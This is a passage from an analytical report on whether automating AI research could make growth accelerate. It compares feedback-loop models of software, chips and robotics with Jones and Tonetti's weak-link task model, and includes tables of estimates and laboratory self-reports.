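Suppose that AI does all software research, where λ/β is 0.8, and a tenth of chip research, where λ/β is 5. Software then contributes 0.8 and chip design contributes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The table shows, in percent, the effect of a 1 percent increase in virtual researchers over successive rounds.

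| Round | Only software research uses AI | Only chip research uses AI | Both use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 1.69 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 2.20 |
| All rounds together | 5 | 2 | no limit |

When AI does research in only software or only chips, each round of improvement is smaller than the one before, and progress fades. When it does research in both, better software and better chips each add virtual researchers, who improve both fields. The loop gain is then 1.3, so growth accelerates.

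Most fields do not share their gains this evenly, so the general model needs a matrix, a table of how strongly each field affects every other. With two fields, let a and d be the effect of each field on itself, and b and c their effects on each other. If a and d are both below 1, the pair accelerates when

b × c > (1 − a)(1 − d)

In the example, b × c is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the right-hand side is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Spillovers have to run in both directions, because if either b or c is zero, the pair cannot accelerate, however large the other is.

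With more fields, one can start from any mix of improvements and apply the matrix repeatedly. Each round eventually equals the previous one multiplied by a constant, the matrix's dominant eigenvalue. Growth accelerates if this eigenvalue is above 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies this condition, from Davidson and colleagues' work, to AI research.

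### Output that pays for research

The model also has an economic loop, in which better technology raises output, which pays for more research. In the two-field example, suppose that 1 percent more virtual researchers, working throughout the economy, raise output by 0.1 percent. If the economy spends a constant share of its output on chips, it buys 0.1 percent more of them, and the loop gain rises from 1.3 to 1.4. If software instead contributed 0.7 and chip design 0.2, their total of 0.9 would fall short of the threshold of 1, but another 0.15 from the economy would raise it to 1.05.

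This loop is probably weak today for the economy as a whole, because computing equipment is still a very small part of GDP. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The loop would strengthen as AI took over more production.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop already operates within individual AI companies. Better models bring in revenue, which buys chips and data for the next models. Revenue at the leading companies has roughly tripled each year. But investors provide much of the money these companies spend, so the companies' budgets depend on expectations as well as sales.

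### The six-year simulation

Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. If AI does all software research and 5 percent of the research in other sectors, growth reaches a singularity within six years. They also find that this result holds even when some tasks are hard to automate, as long as automation advances fast enough.

Adding up estimates from the literature gives a rough idea of which parameters matter most. The software ratio is a central estimate by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and the other two ratios are the ones Trammell and Korinek use. In this sum, research in the rest of the economy contributes only by raising output, which buys more chips. Each 1 percent improvement in technology raises output by 1.5 percent.

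| Field | λ/β | Share of research that AI does | Contribution to the loop gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1.2 | 100% | 1.20 |
| Chip design | 5 | 5% | 0.25 |
| Rest of the economy | 1/3 | 5% | 0.03 |
| Total | | | 1.48 |

Software alone exceeds the threshold here, and having AI do 5 percent of the research in other fields only makes growth accelerate faster. If the software ratio were between about 0.73 and 1, growth would accelerate only with the help of those other fields. If it were 0.5, AI would have to do about 9 percent of the research in them for growth to accelerate. Nearly all of the help comes from chips, whose ratio of 5 may be too high.

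Whether growth accelerates depends on the ratio λ/β, but the date when the equation reaches infinity also depends on λ itself. The next table gives the time until that date for software alone, assuming that efficiency is tripling every year when AI takes over the research.

| λ/β for software | Years if λ = 1 | Years if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 1.2 | 5.5 | 10.9 |
| 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.8 |

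When the ratio is near 1, small changes in it move the predicted date of the singularity by years. Halving λ doubles the time until the singularity, and historical data give a less reliable estimate of λ than of the ratio. The prediction of a singularity "within six years" is therefore one point in a wide range, even if everything else in the model is right.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of λ/β between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that, if nothing else slowed it, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. In the simple equation with λ at 1, the same speed-up takes 1.7 years at a ratio of 1.9 and 4.9 years at 1.2, so they must assume a faster starting pace or a larger gain from each improvement.

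### Software, chip design and chip production

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a rough research note, divides AI progress into three feedback loops. AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or, with robots' help, build more chips. For each loop, Forethought estimates how many times the result doubles when research input doubles. It calls this number r, which corresponds to λ/β in this report.

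For software, most of the evidence comes from how quickly the computing needed for a given task has fallen. Estimates of the ratio are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of planning), 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems. Forethought concludes that the ratio for AI software is around 1 or slightly higher.

For chip technology, Forethought starts from a ratio of 5 for all research inputs. It multiplies this by 60 percent, the assumed share of thinking in chip research, to get 3. Better chips also let developers train more capable models, and Forethought guesses that this doubles the ratio to 6. It then lowers the ratio to 4 because ideas will get harder to find, and somewhat further because today's chips are approaching physical limits.

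The chip production loop needs robots that can build chip factories without people. That condition describes the fully automated economy discussed earlier, in which any positive return to research produces hyperbolic growth. Scarce raw materials could weaken the loop, though in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

| Loop | Estimated λ/β | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance together with the loops above it |
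|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | comfortably above 1 | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | robustly above 1 | 80% | 90% |

Forethought adds the ratios when loops operate together, as in the sums above. The percentages are the judgments of its researchers, who assume that AI already does all the work in each loop and leave out regulation and other human limits. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one was strong enough would be 82.5 percent for the first two and 96.5 percent for all three. Forethought's combined figures are lower, which fits its view that the loops are related. For example, if greater intelligence turned out to help research very little, all three would be weak.

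The loops also differ in speed. According to Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion*, AI will probably automate the software loop first, and the only long delay in that loop is training new models. Chip production is the loop most likely to accelerate, but it probably comes last and has the longest delays, because it requires building factories.

### Efficiency and capability

Adding up virtual researchers assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of a leading AI researcher. Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much work a given number of chips does on those tasks. Doing the same task better also counts as efficiency.

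With a fixed number of chips and human researchers, research accelerates only if AI efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do limit total research. If people must do half the tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, total research can't exceed 5.9 times what people could do alone, however many virtual researchers help them. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and total research can't exceed the sum of what the people and the chips could each do alone.

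For each condition, Tadepalli calculates a return that has to exceed 1. For efficiency, it is

efficiency return = growth of efficiency / growth of research input = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Both growth rates are yearly and continuously compounded, so an efficiency growth rate of 0.92 means the computing needed for a given task falls by about 60 percent a year, and a staff growth rate of 0.86 means the research staff grows about 2.4-fold a year.

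Nobody has a list of all AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from measurements by METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person, and finds the length at which AI fails half the time. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. Based on the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling lets AI do about 60 percent of the work it could not do before. This gives a capability return of 3.45, assuming that the lengths of real AI research tasks follow the same pattern as those of METR's 96 test tasks.

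Tadepalli also repeats the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates. The ranges are 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency return and 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability return. Both returns exceed 1 in 49 percent of the draws. This figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because Tadepalli chose the ranges to cover the available evidence, which comes from the past.

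Efficiency has the lower return in 80 percent of the draws, so it is more likely to be the limit. Knowing efficiency's growth rate exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs combined. Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing needed to train models and run experiments, which could also be a limit.

### How strong the loop is now

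These estimates describe what would happen once AI did most or all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. Their condition is

return on research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI from better software > 1

They set the return on research at 1, because software efficiency and research input have both been tripling every year. For the last term they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests of AI. Multiplying the computing used in training by 2.7 has raised the index by about 6.5 points, and they assume that an equal gain in software efficiency has the same effect. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, meaning that each point on the index has to raise research effort by more than about 15 percent.

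Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded. The table repeats this calculation for other estimates, including the low and high ends of a METR survey of technical workers.

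| Productivity gain over 16 points | Gain per point | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (METR survey, low end) | 2% | 0.14 |
| 2 times (METR survey, high end) | 4% | 0.28 |
| 4 times (Anthropic's staff) | 9% | 0.56 |
| 12 times | 16% | 1.01 |

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, and they think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. But they do not rule out such an acceleration soon, because the 9 percent figure is an average over more than a year and they expect the gain per point to be rising.

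The conclusion also depends on the speed of software progress. One cited estimate is tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research input still tripling, that would raise the return on research to 2.1, and a fourfold productivity gain would be enough for a loop gain of 1.2. Research input has probably also grown faster lately, which would lower the return again. Tadepalli also identifies this return as the uncertain quantity.

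Chan and colleagues also judge that productivity gains have not reached the threshold, though newer systems are probably approaching it. They rely on Cunningham and colleagues' work for this point, so their agreement is not independent evidence. The groups also overlap, since Davidson and Korinek are among Chan's co-authors and Halperin worked with both Davidson and Cunningham. Chan's co-authors also include employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

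### What the laboratories report about themselves

Data on how much of AI companies' research is done by AI comes mainly from the companies themselves. All the figures in this table are self-reported.

| Company | What it reports |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026 |
| Anthropic | The share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026 |
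| Anthropic | In a comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for its 2025 models |
| OpenAI | The share of research computing that goes to coding by AI grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 |
| Google | Staff use AI, to varying degrees, in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas |

These figures measure how much companies use AI, not how much faster research has become. Engineers who write code more quickly may still wait for experiments to finish. Anthropic based its 26 percent on 378 categories of work, weighted by staff time. Tadepalli notes that the company published neither the list nor the individual ratings, so outsiders cannot check the figure. Chan and colleagues also report that GPT-6, OpenAI's newest model, fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish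 in hours or days.

Experiments need a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 percent of the computing OpenAI used for research in 2024 went to the final training of its models, and that experiments used the rest. Chan and colleagues write that if each experiment has to grow along with the largest models, the limited data suggest that better software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion. It is unknown whether experiments have to grow in this way, since researchers can sometimes predict the behaviour of large models from small ones.

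Some improvements in software may also work only on large systems. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate that software for training models improves 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the consequence with an extreme case:

AI capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the level of the software and T is the computing power used for training. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100, and raising A to 1,000 doesn't increase it until there are more chips. Software research would then need progress in chips to keep going, so spillovers from other fields would be essential. But companies may have developed software that needs more chips because they expected to have them. If so, research with a fixed number of chips might find different kinds of improvements.

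### From software to robots and laboratories

Some forecasters expect progress in AI software to lead to progress in every other field. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) opens by quoting one such forecaster, who grants that robotics may take longer but argues that automating AI research is "enough", because automated engineers would solve the remaining problems.

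In the network model, the size of such a spillover depends on how much of a field's research AI can do and on the field's λ/β. Suppose AI can do a quarter of medical research, the part that involves analysing data and designing molecules, and λ/β is one third. Ten times as many virtual researchers would eventually make medical technology about 21 percent better than it would otherwise be. If AI could do all of the research, the same increase would make it 2.2 times as good.

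Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that progress accelerates in narrow capabilities before broad ones. Improving AI software is narrow in the sense that a computer can check the result quickly, as in mathematics, games and programming. An AI could become extremely good at making models more efficient without becoming much better at the work that most of the economy needs. The feedback loop in AI software would then accelerate while economic output hardly changed.

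Chan and colleagues make a similar distinction about data. An AI agent can change a program, run it and quickly see whether it works better. A biologist often waits much longer for results, and they are noisier. Chan and colleagues add that even AI far better than people at everything might not greatly speed up technological progress, because experiments and supply chains take time.

Evidence from fusion and materials science suggests that advances in software help other fields most easily where simulations match reality. DeepMind's tokamak controller worked on the real machine directly after training in a simulator, whereas researchers often failed to make crystals that software had predicted. Better software might improve the simulations, but researchers would need measurements from real furnaces to check.

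Robotics is somewhere between these cases. Epoch AI identifies the main bottleneck as getting robots to work with new objects and in new places, which is largely a problem of software and data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system might discover algorithms that learn from far fewer examples, which could turn narrow progress into broad progress. Robots would benefit directly from such algorithms, but they would still need reducers and other manufactured parts, where software progress helps less.

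Unlike medicine, robotics could also strengthen an acceleration in software, because robots that build chip factories would provide more computing power for research. Medicine can gain from the acceleration, but new drugs do little for AI research. Suppose that software has an effect of 0.8 on itself, robotics has an effect of 0.3 on itself, and a 1 percent improvement in software improves robots by 0.4 percent. The two fields would then accelerate together only if a 1 percent improvement in robots improved software by more than 0.35 percent, through cheaper and more plentiful chips. Today's robots fall far short of that because people still build and equip the factories.

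## Tasks that cannot be automated

People still build and equip chip factories, and their work limits how far better software can speed up the rest of the economy. Economists call a necessary task that improves slowly a "weak link" because it holds back the output of all the others. Charles Jones gives the space shuttle Challenger as an example. One failed seal destroyed the shuttle, however good its other parts were.

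The robot scenario assumes that machines will eventually do every task. If some tasks still require people, growth depends on how many such tasks there are and on whether displaced workers can move into them.

### Output made of many tasks

Suppose a factory needs 20 tasks in equal amounts and has 100 workers, five on each task. A machine then does one of the tasks for free. If its five workers leave, output does not rise, because the other 19 tasks still limit it. If they move to the other tasks, each of those tasks has about 5.3 workers and output rises by about 5 percent. If machines take over 19 tasks and all 100 workers move to the last one, output rises twentyfold.

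The tasks in this factory are perfect complements, with an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0. The general task model allows any value of σ. Machines do a share b of the tasks, people do the rest, and both are spread evenly over their tasks:

Y = [b(K/b)^ρ + (1−b)(L/(1−b))^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

K/b is the capital at work on each machine task and L/(1−b) is the labour on each human task, with one unit of capital doing one person's work. At σ = 0.5 the equation becomes

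Y = 1 / [b²/K + (1−b)²/L]

With 100 workers, 100 units of capital and b = 1/2, output is 200. However much capital is added, output cannot exceed 400 while people do half of the tasks.

### When a task becomes free

Each task adds one term to the sum in square brackets. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the more of a task the economy does, the smaller its term. The term falls to zero when the task becomes free and unlimited. In a competitive market, a task's share of the sum is also its share of national income. Making tasks with an income share v free therefore leaves 1 − v of the sum, and output rises by the factor

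(1−v)^(−σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5 the formula simplifies to 1/(1−v). Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply it to software, which is about 2 percent of American GDP. Unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2 percent at σ = 0.5 and by 0.9 percent at σ = 0.3, the value they prefer.

They also consider cognitive work, meaning everything a person could do remotely on a computer, and assume that it earns a third of national income. If AI did all of it for free, output would rise by nearly a fifth at σ = 0.3. Conversable Economist reports a similar calculation from Jones's essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, in which cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs and output rises by 19 percent. The formula gives that result at σ = 0.2.

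These calculations hold the number of workers on every other task fixed, as if the programmers went home. If people did all the work to begin with and can do any task equally well, moving the freed workers to the remaining tasks multiplies output by another 1/(1−v). The total gain is then

(1−v)^(−1/(1−σ))

The table gives the factor by which output rises in each case.

| Income share of the tasks that become free | σ = 0.5, freed workers stay idle | σ = 0.5, freed workers move | σ = 0.3, freed workers stay idle | σ = 0.3, freed workers move |
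|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| 33% | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 85% | 6.7 | 44 | 2.3 | 15 |
| 95% | 20 | 400 | 3.6 | 72 |

The bottom row shows the case in which people are needed for only one task in twenty. Even at σ = 0, where making tasks free does not by itself raise output, concentrating all workers on the remaining tasks raises output twentyfold. The same equation gives only a small gain from free software, because the other 98 percent of tasks still limit output and few workers are freed to do them.

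The twentyfold gain is relative to an economy in which people did every task, and it requires enough machines to do the other 19. Workers now earn about two thirds of income. If the tasks that would still need people account for 5 percent of income today, the number of workers on those tasks can rise about 13-fold, so output can rise at least 13-fold.

Charles Jones says that making 17 out of 20 tasks infinitely productive can have modest effects on output. If the tasks are equally important and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.3, output would rise 2.3-fold if workers could not move to the remaining three tasks and 15-fold if they could all move freely. The first figure suits a production line in the short run, and the second an economy that has had decades to retrain people.

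Within a single job, workers can move between tasks almost immediately. In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton recommended that hospitals stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better than radiologists. Jones points out that there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Reading scans is only one of their tasks, and the time saved on it can go into the others. But Jones expects the wages of ride-hailing drivers to fall, since AI could take over their whole job.

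### Falling income shares of cheap goods

When σ is below 1, a task's share of national income falls as its output grows relative to total output. At σ = 0.5, a tenfold increase in this ratio cuts the task's income share to a tenth of its previous level. Spending therefore shifts towards activities that improve slowly, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

Computers follow this pattern. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. Jones and Tonetti regard this as evidence that σ is below 1 and as a hint about how much the owners of cheap AI will earn.

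The evidence that σ is below 1 is good, but the decline in computing's share of income does not show how far below. If computing power grew tenfold relative to output after 2000, then with σ at 0.5 and a fixed set of tasks, that share would have fallen to 0.4 percent. The actual fall was smaller, so either σ between computing and everything else is about 0.86, or computers spread to enough new tasks to offset most of the fall. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Bryant Xia model this spread and find that when tasks are gross complements or only weak substitutes, automation of new tasks outweighs the shrinking share of old ones, so capital's share of income rises.

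### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti use the task model to explain past growth in the technology level, A. In their version, firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. When a firm switches a task from people to machines, the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to output. Output rises afterwards, because the machine keeps improving while people hardly get better at the task. Jones and Tonetti doubt that a college graduate today, without a computer, could invert a matrix much faster than one in 1950.

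Their main equation is

growth of A = baseline growth + capital's income share × machines' lead

Baseline growth combines people's improvement at given tasks with every other source of productivity. Machines' lead is how many percentage points faster machine productivity grows each year than human productivity. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the equation gives −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or roughly the 1.2 percent a year in official statistics.

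To separate the two terms, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how quickly machines took over tasks. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each one was in each decade. In private business, the automated share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. The share left to people therefore shrank by about 1.7 percent a year.

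The formula for workers who move implies that this concentration alone should have made labour 1.7/0.7 = 2.4 percent more effective each year. Labour's effectiveness actually grew by 2.3 percent a year, which leaves −0.1 percentage points for baseline growth.

They also calculated how much growth would have been lost if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950 in private business and agriculture, and after 1987 in the other industries.

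| Sector | Growth of A per year | Machines' lead, in points per year | Share of A's growth lost without new automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.2% | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 3.3% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers | 12.8% | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.7% | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1.7% | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software | 1.8% | 3.8 | 50% |

The loss is large because machines confined to their old tasks earn a shrinking share of income, so improving them further matters less each year. In private business, capital's share would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, when it was actually 42 percent.

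Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate how fast tasks were automated. They call this a "heroic measurement", and their results depend heavily on it. If tasks were automated only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, machines in private business would improve only 0.1 points a year faster than people, instead of 3.6, and in software they would improve more slowly than people. The claim that machines improve at least 3 points a year faster than people is therefore much less certain than the growth statistics behind it. The estimates of machines' lead are also lower limits, which hold only if the tasks that firms automate are on average at least as labour-intensive as those they leave to people. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard.

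### Simulated growth to 2060

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti add the ideas equation, setting λ to 1 and β to 3. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output supports more research. Because research in the model uses the same goods as everything else, automating production automates research too.

They run two scenarios. In the slow one, machines keep the lead over people that they have had in private business since 1950. In the fast one, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as those in the computer industry. Each scenario has three versions, in which people keep about 3 percent of tasks forever, lose all of them by some date, or keep a share that shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

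In the slow scenario, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. The three versions are indistinguishable for about 75 years and then diverge. If people keep some tasks forever, growth falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which the model assumes people improve, whereas growth becomes explosive if machines take over every task.

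In the fast scenario, growth starts at 4.2 percent in 2020, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income per person around 2040 is about 2.4 times its old trend. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people go on doing some essential tasks forever. Actual American growth in the early 2020s was far below the scenario's 4 to 6 percent a year. The scenario describes how an economy could accelerate once all its machines improved like computers.

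The loop gain explains the difference between the scenarios. In the version where people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero, it is

loop gain = (λ/β) × (people's gain + 0.57 × machines' gain)

A 1 percent increase in ideas makes people 0.5 percent more productive. It makes machines 4.13 percent more productive in the slow scenario and 9.96 percent in the fast one. The loop gain calculation multiplies the machine figure by 0.57, which is capital's share of income (about 36 percent) divided by labour's share. The loop gain is 0.95 in the slow scenario and 2.06 in the fast one.

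A gain of 0.95 is close to the threshold of 1. It supports long-run growth of 19 percent a year, although the economy takes centuries to reach that rate. If capital's share settled at 38 percent instead of 36, the gain would be 1.01 and growth would eventually explode. The slow scenario is therefore a forecast of slow change over the next few generations, and is of little use for predicting the long-run outcome.

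Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for the time until output becomes infinite:

years = 1 / [(loop gain − 1) × initial growth rate]

For the fast scenario, 1/(1.06 × 0.042) is about 23 years. The full simulation takes about 40.

Charles Jones warns that weak links delay the benefits of AI, because nearly all of them have to be automated first, but may bring the harms sooner, because damaging a single link can be enough to cause them. He gives the example of someone using an AI that is superhuman at programming to hack the financial system.

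### Figures that changed between versions

The paper is a preliminary draft, and its numbers have changed several times in 2026. The February column comes from the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), the March column from version 0.4, dated 29 March, and the May column from the slides for Charles Jones's 1 May talk. The figures on the slides' income and growth charts are undated, but they fit the same years as in March.

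| Result | February | March | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead, in points per year | at least 5 | at least 3 | not given |
| Income above trend in 2040, slow scenario | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| Income above trend in 2060, slow scenario | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| Growth in 2040, fast scenario | no such scenario | 9.6% | 13.0% |

The two figures for machines' lead are not quite comparable, because the February one measured machines against people's improvement and other productivity growth combined. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI*, a student's summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, reports that automation explained around half of past growth and that full automation would bring infinite income in about two centuries. By March, the estimates were that stopping automation in 1950 would have removed 87 percent of the growth in A, and that the fast scenario would reach infinite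 income in about four decades.

In the May slides, the fast scenario, named "Moore's Law Everywhere", ends with income per person 23.5 times its old trend around 2050, compared with 7.4 times in the March version. The near-term results changed a great deal in the fast scenario but hardly at all in the slow one, as one would expect from a model in which growth leads to more growth.

### Automating part of research

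Research also consists of tasks that depend on one another. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, asks how much faster a laboratory with a fixed budget could make progress if AI did some of the tasks. In his model, each task is assigned to people or machines, and the laboratory can divide its money as it likes. Research is only about 3 percent of the economy, so he treats wages and the price of machines as given.

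If AI does a share b of the research tasks and costs 1/c as much as a person for the same work, progress speeds up by the factor

[b × c^(−(1−σ)) + (1−b)]^(−1/(1−σ))

The table applies this at σ = 0.5, compared with a laboratory in which people do everything.

| Share of research tasks that AI does | AI 10 times cheaper than people | 1,000 times cheaper | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
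| 50% | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 6.8 | 61 | 100 |

When AI does half the tasks, making it a hundred times cheaper raises the speed-up only from 2.3 to 3.8. Extending it to 90 percent of tasks at the original cost raises the speed-up from 2.3 to 6.8. As long as AI does only part of the work, the share of tasks it can do matters more than how well it does them.

Benjamin Jones has an even simpler rule for small improvements, in which a 1 percent improvement in machines speeds up progress by 1 percent times the machines' share of research spending. If a laboratory spends a tenth of its budget on machines, progress speeds up by 0.1 percent. The machines' share of spending can never exceed the share of tasks they do, and it shrinks as machines get cheaper.

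The last column uses the formula from the table of free tasks, for the case where workers can move between tasks. The same formula gives the limit of 5.9 that Tadepalli calculated for research with half the tasks automated. At σ = 0.3 instead of 0.61, that limit would be 2.7.

The laboratory in this model can turn every dollar saved on one task into more work on another. Money saved on designing a drug can pay for more clinical trials, but it cannot make a 52-week trial finish sooner. For research of that kind, the table overstates how quickly results would arrive.

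### Which tasks might remain

Jones and Tonetti suggest several tasks that people may keep for decades, including calming an elderly patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. Not all of these limit the rest of the economy. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses the economist Pascual Restrepo's definition of a bottleneck, which is a task whose quantity, or the value of an extra unit of it, must grow without limit for total output to do so. Rewiring might be a bottleneck, because factories need it. Professional sport probably would not be, because an economy could build any number of power stations without it.

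The same paper considers physical tasks that act as bottlenecks. If computing power has an upper limit, a high cost of automating these tasks can be enough to keep people doing them. If computing power grows without limit, people still have work only if some essential physical task cannot be automated at any cost.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the last weak link is checking what AI has done. Even if AI did 99 percent of the work, the 1 percent that consists of human oversight would prevent a singularity. Output also stays finite in the task model, but moving everyone from all tasks to 1 percent of them can still raise it at least a hundredfold.

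### Disagreements about the inputs

Much of the dispute over weak links is about which numbers to put into the model. Binder replies that automation frees workers for the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti's simulations already include this effect, but their calculations for free software and free cognitive work leave it out. In the cognitive work example, moving the freed half of the workforce to other human tasks would raise the gain from 19 to 48 percent at σ = 0.3, even with no more capital. Binder's robots and computers can double industrial output about once a year. At that pace, output would grow twentyfold in a little over four years, so an economy with a few human tasks left could grow extremely fast before those tasks stopped it. It is unclear how soon people's share of tasks could become that small.

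*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Davidson and colleagues' network model with Jones and Tonetti's because the network model allows a singularity despite bottlenecks, provided that automation advances fast enough. The task model gives a rough estimate of the speed required. If machines take over x percent of the remaining human tasks each year, and there is enough capital to keep labour's income share constant, automation alone raises output per person by x/(1−σ) percent a year. The table uses σ = 0.3 and starts with people doing 19 percent of tasks, which is ChatGPT's estimate for 2023.

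| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Growth of output per person | Years until people do only 1 percent of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (private business since 1950) | 2.4% | 173 |
| 4% (computer industry) | 5.7% | 74 |
| 10% | 14% | 29 |
| 21% | 30% | 14 |

Explosive growth of 30 percent a year would require automation about twelve times as fast as its average since 1950 and five times as fast as in the computer industry. These rates are constant, but in simulations by Jones and Tonetti and by Davidson and colleagues, automation speeds up as it proceeds, so the later stages take less time than the table shows.

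Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts the model but disputes the speed. The blogger thinks more optimistic inputs would produce his own forecast of at least 30 percent growth by 2040. He attributes nearly all of his disagreement with Jones to his expectation that robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person around the end of this decade. He also notes that σ stops mattering once the remaining weak links are not human. In the equation, when b reaches 1, output depends only on capital, whatever the value of σ.

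His evidence is the rapid growth in the length of computer tasks that AI can complete. His claim that the pattern extends to physical work is the weakest step in the argument. He thinks software is no longer the main obstacle to replacing workers with robots, but the transfer problem that Epoch AI identified is largely one of software and data. He is right that Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, could not show any acceleration caused by recent AI.

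The value of σ is also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 in March, while Bayesian Investor's post cites 0.2 from the version of their paper he read in the summer. Their choice relies on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, including a 2022 review of many estimates that arrives at 0.3 and two studies from 2021 and 2025 with estimates from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that these figures are upper limits for σ between tasks, because firms can also replace labour by automating more tasks. In the table above, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 would raise growth at today's pace of automation from 2.4 to 3.4 percent a year, a much smaller effect than that of a fivefold change in the speed of automation.

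### Disagreements about the model

Dominic Coey objects mainly to the equations. In a post from 11 March, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026), he writes that Jones and Tonetti's account of the past is very reasonable but that nothing in the model is specific to AI. He lists ways the model might change but does not propose a different speed of automation. He was responding to the February version, before the fast scenario existed.

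In Jones and Tonetti's model, every idea improves machines at all tasks by the same percentage. Coey instead expects inventors to concentrate on the tasks that hold everything else back, because those pay best. The model includes this incentive, since scarce tasks earn a growing share of income. But a high reward does not guarantee that anyone can find the invention, and the last task left would have to be unusually hard to automate.

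The model also has a single stock of ideas, so it does not distinguish AI that improves AI from any other progress. Coey suggests separate stocks for different kinds of ideas. Davidson and colleagues' network model already has these, and its feedback loops through software and chips can push the total gain above 1 while the rest of the economy lags.

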